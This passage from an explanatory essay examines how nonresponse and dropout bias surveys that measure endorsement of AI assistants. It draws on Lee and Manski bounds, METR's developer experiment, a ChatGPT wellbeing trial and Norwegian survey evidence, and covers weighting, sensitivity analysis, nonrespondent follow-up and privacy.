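| Old version | 30 | 0 | 90 | 33% |
| New version | 30 | 30 | 90 | 67% |

The new version seems 33 points better, although no always-responder has changed their mind. Because the response rates are equal, Lee's method removes no answers and also gives an effect of exactly 33 points. A company that only compared the response rates would miss this error.

Lee suggests a partial check for cases like this. If the response rates match and monotonicity holds, the two groups of respondents should have had similar traits before the test. If the new version's respondents include many more long-standing subscribers, for example, the change has probably led some people to respond and others not to. The check would miss a swap between critics and enthusiasts who looked alike in the company's records.

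Without monotonicity, researchers can still calculate useful bounds if the two response rates add up to more than 100%, because some people must then be willing to answer under both versions. In the main example, the rates add up to 24%, so there may be no always-responders, and the two groups who answered could be entirely different kinds of people.

Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, notes that it is sometimes unclear whether monotonicity holds and that researchers often find the bounds too wide to be informative. Okamoto proposes a weaker form of the assumption, combined with an assumption about the shape of the outcome distribution that helps narrow the bounds. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) describes earlier work that tightened Lee's bounds using the number of calls needed to reach each person. A company could similarly record how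 many reminders each user needed.

### METR's experiment with programmers

The examples so far mostly involve missing critics, but an experiment can also lose a product's strongest supporters. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, found this when it tried to repeat a study of AI programming tools (METR, 2026). The original study, in early 2025, had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI.

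The new experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original study. Developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. It collected data on more than 800 tasks. By then many developers relied on AI agents, and some refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One wrote that they "avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours" when the same work would take 20 hours by hand.

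METR's raw estimates show the change in time per task when developers could use AI:

| Group | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, later study | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, later study | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks the later figures probably understate the benefit of AI, because the missing developers and tasks were the ones people expected AI to help most. If AI halves the time for 40 of every 100 tasks and makes no difference to the other 60, the average saving is 20%. If developers hold back half of those 40 tasks, the average saving among the tasks they submit is 12.5%.

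Developers held these tasks back before METR assigned them, so the AI and no-AI groups still contained comparable tasks. The experiment could fairly estimate AI's effect on the tasks that developers submitted, but those tasks didn't represent all of their work. After assignment, some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had told them not to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This makes the groups less comparable. If developers abandoned the slowest no-AI tasks, work without AI would look faster than it was.

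METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. METR thought higher expectations of AI were the main cause, though the experiment didn't vary pay separately. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made their time on any one task hard to measure. METR concluded that developers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

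It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which it chooses the tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but those who most valued AI would have more reason to stay out of the experiment. Any trial that asks people to give up an assistant can underestimate how much people value it, because the keenest users may refuse to join or may drop out when they lose access.

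### Dropout in a chatbot trial

A trial can also lose people because of its own rules. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation. Participants received $100 for completing the study.

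Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 (39%) completed the study, and the analysis covers only those 981. It excludes anyone who missed the daily task for three days in a row, wrote very few messages, didn't complete the surveys within 72 hours, or didn't stick to their assigned text or voice mode.

The last rule could affect the groups unequally. The researchers had switched off voice for the text groups, but for technical reasons people in the voice groups could still type. Someone in a voice group who disliked the voice and went back to typing could therefore be removed from the study, while people in the text groups had no way to break the rule. The voice groups may have ended up with more people who were comfortable with their assigned mode.

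An intention-to-treat analysis would have kept everyone in their original group and continued to survey them, even if they switched modes or stopped using ChatGPT. The overall completion rate doesn't show how badly the exclusions affected the comparison, because that depends on who dropped out of each group. The study also measured satisfaction with the chatbot, but people who got fed up with it and quit are missing from the final sample.

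The main analysis also adjusted for how long people spent with the chatbot each day. The assignment affected that time, with people given the expressive voice averaging 6.2 minutes a day and people given text averaging 4.4. Someone who chats for six minutes a day is typical of the expressive voice group but may be unusually keen for the text group. Comparing people with equal usage can therefore undo some of the balance that random assignment created. Fang and colleagues report that people in the voice groups were less lonely than those in the text groups after adjusting for time, but this isn't the overall effect of giving people a voice assistant.

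OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's public summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, describes a trial with "nearly 1,000 participants". The limitations it lists include the reliance on self-reports and the focus on English speakers in the United States, but not the loss of the other 1,558 people who enrolled.

Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping dropouts in the analysis and showing how much the result depends on assumptions about them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments in which people discussed conspiracy theories with a chatbot. For people who dropped out, the main analysis reused their answer from before the conversation, which assumes that the chatbot had no effect on them. The researchers also calculated Lee bounds, which instead assume monotonicity, meaning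 that assignment to a treatment affects dropout in only one direction. A company could likewise reuse an earlier endorsement answer for someone who had left, but that person may have left because they had changed their mind.

### Dropout in Facebook experiments

Experiments that pay people to give up Facebook have had similar problems. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues compared their own Facebook deactivation experiment with earlier ones. In one earlier study, 1,765 people began, but only 151 were both randomized and present for the final survey. Several others dropped participants who didn't follow instructions, such as those who kept using Facebook.

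Dropping those people can mislead in the same way as comparing only an assistant's continuing users. People who can't manage four weeks without Facebook may be more attached to it than those who can, so dropping them may leave a group that finds giving it up easier. Allcott and colleagues note that such a study can instead be treated as a randomized encouragement design. Researchers keep everyone in the group they were assigned to and treat the assignment as encouragement to give up Facebook, which some people don't follow. They can measure the effect of the encouragement on everyone, then use the share of people who complied to estimate the effect of actually giving up Facebook.

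This approach deals with people who don't follow their assigned treatment but still answer the final survey. It doesn't recover the answers of people who drop out. In another of the earlier experiments, 12% of the treatment group and 26% of the control group dropped out. Suppose each group had started with 1,000 people, and 60% of those who finished in each group said they were happy. The simple comparison would show no effect, while Lee's bounds would run from −8 to +11 points. Because the completion rates, 88% and 74%, add up to more than 100%, bounds could also be calculated without assuming monotonicity. Those would run from −28 to +33 points.

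## What cannot be corrected when the product controls who stays

The maker of an AI assistant helps determine who is missing from its surveys. It decides how the assistant behaves, how easy it is to cancel and when the survey appears, all of which affect who leaves and who replies. A polling firm also has to guess what voters who don't respond think, but it doesn't change the electorate between polls.

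### People with no chance of answering

Weighting can't correct for the absence of people who quit an assistant before the survey appeared inside it. Suppose 1,000 people start using an assistant and 600 are still using it when the survey runs. The company weights the answers so that they perfectly represent those 600, and finds that 75% of them, or 450 people, endorse their use. The true rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 45%, if none of the 400 who left endorse their use, to 85%, if all of them do.

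The company's software may not warn it about this. A response model fitted to the full list of sign-ups can give someone who left in March a small positive chance of answering, based on people with similar records who stayed. The company then gets a figure for all 1,000 people, but only by assuming that leavers share the opinions of similar people who stayed.

Some respondents resemble leavers. A few quit and came back, and others were about to quit when they received the survey. Their answers are worth studying separately, but people who come back may think better of the assistant than people who stay away. The company can find out whether they do only by asking some of the people who stayed away.

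### Traits that the product has changed

Companies often weight their answers by how much people use the product. But a new version can change how much they use it. In this invented example, a new version turns 100 heavy users into light users, and nobody's opinion changes:

| | Old version: users | Old version: endorse | New version: users | New version: endorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 500 | 400 (80%) | 400 | 340 (85%) |
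| Light users | 500 | 200 (40%) | 600 | 260 (43%) |
| All | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 1,000 | 600 (60%) |

The endorsement rate rises in both groups, because the 100 people who moved were less favourable than the average heavy user and more favourable than the average light user. If the company compares the versions as though half the users were heavy users under both, the score rises from 60% to 64%.

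The company can avoid this error by weighting each version's answers to that version's own mix of users. Yildiz and colleagues allow for this, since the recorded traits in their framework can depend on which version a person received. But the company needs records for everyone who started with each version, including those who left, and it still has to assume that answers are missing at random.

Information collected before someone first uses the assistant is safer, because the assistant can't have affected it. A company could ask people at sign-up what they want help with, how much they have used AI before and what they expect. Such records would probably help, but even good ones can leave most of the bias in place.

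Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, tested this with a survey that Norway's national statistics agency ran in spring 2020 about how lockdown affected people's work. Official records showed the earnings and employment of everyone the agency had invited, so the researchers could check the survey's estimates against them. They weighted the answers by age, sex, immigration status and years of schooling. Among people offered the largest incentive to take part, the estimated share who had lost their jobs was 2.1 percentage points too high before weighting and 4.6 points too high afterwards. These traits predicted both employment and willingness to answer, but people of the same age and schooling still differed in ways that affected whether they replied, and weighting gave some of those differences more influence on the estimate.

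### Response habits learned from an earlier version

A company might carefully follow up the nonrespondents to one survey, learn how much more often endorsers answer, and use this to correct later surveys. Suppose the company invites 10,000 users of the old version, half of whom endorse it. The follow-up shows that endorsers have a 3% chance of answering and other users a 1.5% chance.

The company then releases a new version that half of its users would also endorse. This version makes endorsers keener to answer and critics less so, and their chances become 4% and 1%. The company again invites 10,000 people and applies the old correction:

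| | Endorsements | Other answers | Raw score | Corrected score | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 150 | 75 | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| New version | 200 | 50 | 80% | 67% | 50% |

The corrected score rises by 17 points although opinions are the same. The company can't detect the error by checking that its weights add up, because its estimates of 6,667 endorsers (200/0.03) and 3,333 other users (50/0.015) total exactly 10,000.

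This matters less if people's response behaviour is stable. Some people answer nearly every survey and others almost none, whatever they think of the product, and a small change to the assistant may not alter that. Some statistical methods assume similar stability. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) uses repeated attempts to contact people and assumes that the link between a person's answer and their reluctance to respond is the same at each attempt. In simulations, moderate violations of this assumption caused little bias, but severe ones could cause a lot.

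That method assumes only that reluctance stays stable between calls in one survey. An assistant's maker would have to assume that it stays stable while the product changes. That is reasonable for a faster version with the same personality, but doubtful if the new version refuses more requests or flatters its users. The company could repeat the follow-up after each major release.

### A corrected score as a target

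A corrected score equals the true rate plus whatever error remains after correction. If a company keeps the version with the highest corrected score, it will favour versions whose errors happen to be positive.

Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions, and the errors left after correction vary between versions with a standard deviation of three points. The highest of the 20 scores will, on average, be between five and six points too high. A larger survey won't fix this, because these aren't sampling errors. Testing the winner again with the same correction will tend to reproduce its lead.

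A flawed correction can still be useful when the versions differ greatly in quality. If true endorsement rates vary with a standard deviation of six points, about 80% of the winner's lead will typically be real. But once developers have made the obvious improvements, the remaining differences may be small. If true rates vary by only 1.5 points, about 20% of the lead will be real. (Both figures assume that quality and error are unrelated and follow bell curves.)

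Automatic monitoring might not reveal the problem. Morandi and Viswanathan propose an alert that triggers when the ratings on a topic change, though they have not tested it on a live product. The alert could show that the share of thumbs up had risen, but the company would still have to find out whether the replies had improved or different people were rating them.

### Worst-case bounds

A company that doesn't want to assume anything about missing people can work out the lowest and highest endorsement rates that fit its data. The economist Charles Manski set out this method in 1989. In the lowest case, nobody who is missing endorses the assistant, and in the highest case everybody does:

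lowest rate = share who answered × share of respondents who endorse

highest rate = lowest rate + share who didn't answer

If 20% of the starting cohort answer and 80% of those respondents endorse their use, the endorsement rate for the whole cohort could be anywhere from 16% (0.2 × 0.8), if no nonrespondents endorse theirs, to 96% (16% + 80%), if all of them do. The range is 80 points wide because 80% of the cohort didn't answer.

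The 20% must be a share of the starting cohort, not of the people invited. If 20% of current users answer but half of the cohort has left, only 10% of the cohort has answered, and the range is 8% to 98%.

Comparisons between versions are even less certain. Suppose 20% of each version's users answer, and the endorsement rate among those who answer is 80% for version A and 90% for version B. The rate among all users is then between 16% and 96% for A and between 18% and 98% for B, so B's rate could be anywhere from 78 points lower than A's to 82 points higher. Lee's bounds are usually much narrower, but they cover only people who would answer whichever version they used.

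Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, applied the method to an American survey that began in 1979 and interviewed the same young people every year. By 1991 the survey had employment information for 5,556 of the 6,812 people it originally selected, of whom 78% were employed. The true rate was therefore between 64% and 82%. Sampling error added only about one point at each end. Horowitz and Manski conclude that missing answers are usually a much bigger problem than sampling error, unless the sample is small or nearly everyone responds.

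They also calculated the employment rate that the survey's weights implied for nonrespondents. The weighted rate of 79.6% could be right only if 86.7% of nonrespondents had jobs, but other researchers had found that people who dropped out of the survey had lower employment rates than those who stayed. A company can check its own corrections in the same way. If 20% of a cohort answer, 80% of them endorse the assistant and weighting lowers the estimate to 70%, the weights imply that 67.5% of nonrespondents endorse it. The company can then judge whether that is plausible for a group that includes everyone who quit.

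### Narrowing the range

Assumptions about the missing people make the range narrower. The table uses the same survey, in which 20% answered and 80% of them endorsed their use:

| Assumption about people who didn't answer | Possible true rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16% to 96% |
| They endorse the assistant no more often than respondents | 16% to 80% |
| Between 30% and 70% of them endorse it | 40% to 72% |
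| Their rate is at most 20 points below that of respondents, and no higher | 64% to 80% |
| Their rate is the same as that of respondents | 80% |

The raw score relies on the last and strongest of these assumptions. Manski (2016), in *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse*, notes that government agencies also usually publish single figures and rely on weights or filled-in answers to account for people who did not respond.

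*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) shows how much the assumptions matter in an election poll. In summer 2024, pollsters for the *New York Times* and Siena College called more than 113,000 voters and got 1,532 responses, a response rate of 1.4%. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump. The usual margin of sampling error would be 2.5 points.

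Dominitz and Manski replaced this margin with a "total margin of error", which also allows for bias from missing answers. With no assumption about the silent voters, the estimate of Trump's support was 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Assuming that between 30% and 70% of silent voters preferred Trump cut the margin to 19.7 points. Assuming instead that silent voters were up to 10 points less likely than respondents to prefer Trump cut it to 5.1 points, but also lowered the estimate to 49.5%, so Trump was no longer ahead. They also show that weighting by traits such as age can't narrow the margin unless the pollster knows something about silent voters' preferences.

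Even a modest assumption about people who don't respond can be wrong. In the Norwegian survey, people who took part only when offered a larger incentive were more likely to have had a job before lockdown than those who took part without it. People who refused altogether were less likely to have had a job, though the pattern among participants might suggest they were at least as likely. When Dutz and colleagues made this kind of assumption about six outcomes, the resulting range missed the true value every time.

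### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis shows how the result changes as an assumption changes. For an endorsement survey, the simplest approach is to vary the gap between the endorsement rates of respondents and nonrespondents. If 20% of people answer and 80% of them endorse the assistant,

true rate = 80% − 0.8 × gap

The true rate is 80% with no gap, 72% with a gap of 10 points, and 64% with a gap of 20 points. The company can also report the gap that would overturn its conclusion. Here, a majority of users endorse the assistant unless the gap is 37.5 points or more.

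Medical researchers use similar methods. *Sensitivity analysis for nonignorable missing values in blended analysis framework* (2025), a study of weight-loss surgery patients' health records, varies a number that measures how far missing values differ from what the recorded data would predict. It cautions that the conclusions depend on the range of values the researcher tries. When researchers can't justify a range in advance, *Robustness intervals for competing risks analysis* (2025) suggests reporting the largest departure from missing at random at which a finding is still statistically significant.

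Small differences between versions are especially unreliable. Suppose 20% of people answer under each of two versions, and the scores are 80% for version A and 84% for version B. If the gap between respondents and nonrespondents is the same under both versions, B is four points better. If the gap is five points larger under B, the two versions are equally good. A version that drives away a few more critics could easily widen the gap that much, so a sensitivity analysis should let the gap differ between versions.

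### Enrolling people at first use

To narrow the range without relying on assumptions, the company needs answers from people who would otherwise be missing. It could randomly sample new users on their first day and ask permission to contact them later, even if they stop using the assistant. It would record an e-mail address or phone number for each and survey them all on the same schedule. This follows Apple's advice to sample from a list that includes more than the users active in a fixed period.

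The American employment survey shows that such a group can last, since it still had answers from 82% of the people first selected twelve years after it began. But it was a large research project with yearly interviews, and few people would feel as committed to a study of a chatbot. Some new users would also refuse to join. If 30% refuse, the range for the whole cohort will be at least 30 points wide, even if everyone else answers every survey.

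The company must contact people who have stopped using the assistant outside the product, by e-mail, text message, phone or post. Norway's statistics agency had e-mail addresses for 89% of the people in its sample and phone numbers for 90%. A company may have only an old e-mail address for a former user, or no contact details if the person never had an account. It should still count these people as missing from the survey.

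### Surveyors with their own list of people

An independent surveyor can start from a list that the company doesn't control. The Norwegian agency drew its sample from a register of the whole adult population. In the United States, research organizations such as NORC at the University of Chicago recruit panels by random selection from the general population. NORC's panel is called AmeriSpeak, and Dutwin (2025) argues for such panels in *It's Time to Be Honest About the Limitations of Nonprobability Survey Panels*, published on NORC's own website.

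People join a general panel before anyone asks them about a particular assistant, so their opinion of it is unlikely to have affected whether they joined. The company also can't change the panel's membership by changing its product. But the surveyor has to ask people whether they have ever used the assistant, and some will have forgotten a brief trial. If 2% of adults started using it in the relevant period, a panel of 10,000 would contain about 200 of these new users. Panels also have low response rates. Dominitz and Manski cite a Pew Research Center poll in which the cumulative response rate was 4%.

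Smith (2009), in *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey*, describes a study designed to compare working conditions between American hospitals. The researchers could have sampled hospitals and then nurses within them, but they feared that some hospitals would refuse for reasons connected with those conditions. Instead, they wrote directly to about 165,000 nurses in California and Pennsylvania and asked where they worked, so a hospital could not keep its nurses out of the study by refusing to take part. Similarly, an employer that has switched off an assistant's built-in survey would have less control over a survey that reached its staff at home.

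### Randomized incentives

A company can test for nonresponse bias by offering randomly chosen groups different payments for taking the survey. The groups should hold the same opinions on average. If the payment doesn't change what people say, a difference in endorsement between the groups' respondents means that willingness to answer is related to opinion.

In the Norwegian survey, Dutz and colleagues offered people either no incentive or up to a 10% chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Without an incentive, 45.7% took part, and 7.5% of them said they had applied for unemployment benefits. In the group with the best chance of winning, 51.6% took part, and 10.4% of them had applied.

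By these figures, the extra respondents were also more likely to have applied for benefits. When no incentive was offered, 457 of every 1,000 people invited answered, and about 34 of them had applied. With the highest incentive, 516 answered, and about 54 had applied. The incentive therefore brought in 59 more people, of whom about 20, or roughly a third, had applied, compared with 7.5% of those who answered without an incentive.

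Paying people more to take part made the sample less representative in some ways. Participants' average earnings before lockdown were 18% above the true figure in the group offered no incentive and 30% above it in the group offered the highest incentive. Without assumptions about nonrespondents, the employment rate before lockdown could have been anywhere from 30% to 83%. The true rate was 57%, but a standard Heckman selection model gave an estimate of 83%.

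Dutz and colleagues found a likely reason for the failure. Some people saw the invitation and decided the incentive was too small, while others probably never saw it. People who responded because of the incentive tended to have higher earnings before lockdown, whereas those who responded only after a later reminder tended to have lower earnings. A model that assumes a single scale of reluctance can't represent both groups. When the researchers modelled them separately, their estimates were closer to the truth.

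An assistant's maker faces the same two groups. A $10 offer may persuade someone who usually closes the pop-up, but it won't reach someone who no longer opens the app. Using reminders to learn about the second group also assumes that people would give the same answer before and after the reminder. Dutz and colleagues consider that reasonable for past earnings but less so for attitudes. Payment might also lead people to answer more favorably about the company paying them. In the Norwegian survey, 98% of answers about benefit applications matched official records, but there are no records to check opinions against.

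### Following up a random sample of nonrespondents

A company can pick a small random sample of the people who didn't answer and try very hard to reach them, instead of chasing everyone. The method dates from 1946. Hansen and Hurwitz recommend it for postal surveys in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (2004), a reprinted excerpt from their original article.

Suppose a company surveys a starting cohort of 1,000 people. 200 answer, and 160 of them (80%) endorse their use. The company picks 80 of the 800 silent people at random and contacts them by e-mail and phone, with a payment and a one-question form. 60 reply, and 27 of them (45%) endorse their use. The silent people make up 80% of the cohort, so the estimate is

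0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 45% = 52%

This assumes that the 20 people who still didn't reply have the same opinions as the 60 who did. The company can drop that assumption by using worst-case bounds for the 20. If none of them endorse their use, the rate among the 80 is 27/80, or 34%. If all of them do, it is 47/80, or 59%. The range for the whole cohort is therefore

lowest rate: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 33.75% = 43%

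highest rate: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 58.75% = 63%

Before the follow-up, the range was 16% to 96%. Sixty replies narrowed it from 80 points wide to 20. If the company had instead sent a general reminder to all 800 silent people and received 60 replies, 740 people would still be missing and the range would be 74 points wide. The follow-up narrows the range more because the company chose the 80 people at random, so they represent the other 720. But the small sample adds sampling error. The estimate of 52% has a margin of about 10 points, and the company would need about four times as many replies to halve it.

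The range also depends heavily on how many of the chosen people reply. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) describes two American surveys in which about 40% of the people chosen for such a follow-up took part. At that rate, the range in the example would be 48 points wide. The General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, picked a random half of the 2,171 households that had not taken part after ten weeks and pursued them for about ten more. Those who took part in this second stage were more likely to work full time, have a degree and live in a large city.

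The nurse study did much better. Only 27% of nurses in California and 39% in Pennsylvania answered the first questionnaire. The researchers then followed up 1,300 of those who hadn't, and 91% replied, thanks to payments and especially a shorter form. More of the late respondents were men, but they were about as satisfied with their jobs as the first group. On a scale from 1 (very satisfied) to 4, the averages were 1.83 for the first respondents and 1.79 for the late ones in California, and 1.98 and 2.00 in Pennsylvania. Low response caused almost no bias on that question, although the late respondents in Pennsylvania reported slightly more burnout.

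A company might likewise find that its raw score was about right, but it could not know that without the follow-up, and it would have to check again after changing the assistant. The nurses' result is also limited evidence about people who have quit a product, because the satisfaction question was about the nurses' current jobs.

*A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) proposes a method that needs less data, extrapolating from people who answer early and late to those who never answer. This would be cheaper than a random follow-up, but the Norwegian results show the risk, because the trend among late respondents was the opposite of the trend among paid ones.

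### Counting silence as non-endorsement

Dividing endorsements by the size of the starting cohort gives the bottom of Manski's range because, like the eBay measure, it counts silence as a bad result. In the example without a follow-up, the score would be 16%.

Every scoring rule gives missing people some value, whether or not the company intends it to. Leaving them out of the average amounts to assuming that they endorse the assistant at the same rate as respondents, here 80%, so a critic who stops answering goes from 0 to 0.8. When nothing is known about nonrespondents, Dominitz and Manski recommend using the middle of Manski's range, which counts each missing person as 0.5. Only a value of 0 removes the reward for losing critics, because a critic then counts as 0 whether they answer, ignore the survey or quit.

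But satisfied people who leave also count as 0. Suppose 1,000 people start using each of two versions. Version A has 600 endorsers, 500 of whom still use it when the survey runs. Version B solves people's problems faster, so it has 700 endorsers, but only 400 still use it because the rest no longer need it. If 10% of the remaining endorsers answer, version A scores 5% and version B scores 4%, even though more people endorse version B.

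The rule also rewards a company for pressing people to stay or reply. The company could hide the cancel button, send repeated reminders to people who seem happy, or make the assistant plead with users who are about to leave. Every extra endorsement would raise the score, even one from a person who stayed only because leaving was difficult.

These problems shrink when few people fail to respond. If the company counts only the 20 people who ignored the follow-up as non-endorsers, the score is 43%, nine points below the main estimate. Satisfied leavers who reply count as endorsers, so their leaving no longer lowers the score much. If an outside organization runs the follow-up, the company has fewer ways to influence who replies. If critics stop responding because of a new version, more of them will be in the pool from which the follow-up sample is drawn, which lowers the estimate for that pool.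 The company could use a cheap in-product score for everyday decisions and require a major new version to pass this stricter test.

### Cost, privacy and consent

Smith's nurse study gives two reasons why surveyors rarely use the Hansen and Hurwitz method. People who have refused once are hard to persuade, and organizations prefer to spend their money on the largest possible sample. Each additional attempt can also cost more than the last. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, by Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel, describes business surveys where this happens at most stages of follow-up with large firms.

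Following up with a random sample of nonrespondents keeps the total cost down. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes how Statistics Canada tried this in its Canadian Social Survey. People could answer online, and the agency phoned a random 75% of those who hadn't done so in one round and 50% in another. In simulations, phoning fewer people added little bias when a suitable weighting method was used. But the weighting couldn't remove bias from unrecorded traits, such as how busy people were, that affected both their answers and their willingness to respond even when phoned.

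A company with millions of users can afford these follow-ups. If each completed one cost $50 in payments and staff time, 400 replies would cost $20,000. Delay may be a bigger obstacle, because a team that releases a new version every month can't wait six months to learn whether people regret using the last one. The company could follow up a new cohort every few months and use the results to check its faster measures.

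Following people after they leave also raises privacy problems. Someone who closes an account may reasonably expect the company to forget them, and a record of who used a companion app or asked for advice about a divorce is sensitive even without the conversations. The company should ask permission at sign-up, separately from its general terms. It should say how many times it will contact people and for how long, and delete their contact details when that period ends. An outside surveyor could hold the names and give the company only totals.

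Some people will refuse, withdraw later or ask the company to erase their data. The company should respect these choices and count these people as missing, which widens the range of possible endorsement rates. It should not guess their opinions from old conversations to make the range look narrower. A survey invitation that links back to the app could also harm someone who has struggled to give up an AI companion by tempting them to return, so the company should host the form on a separate site and not ask anyone to come back.
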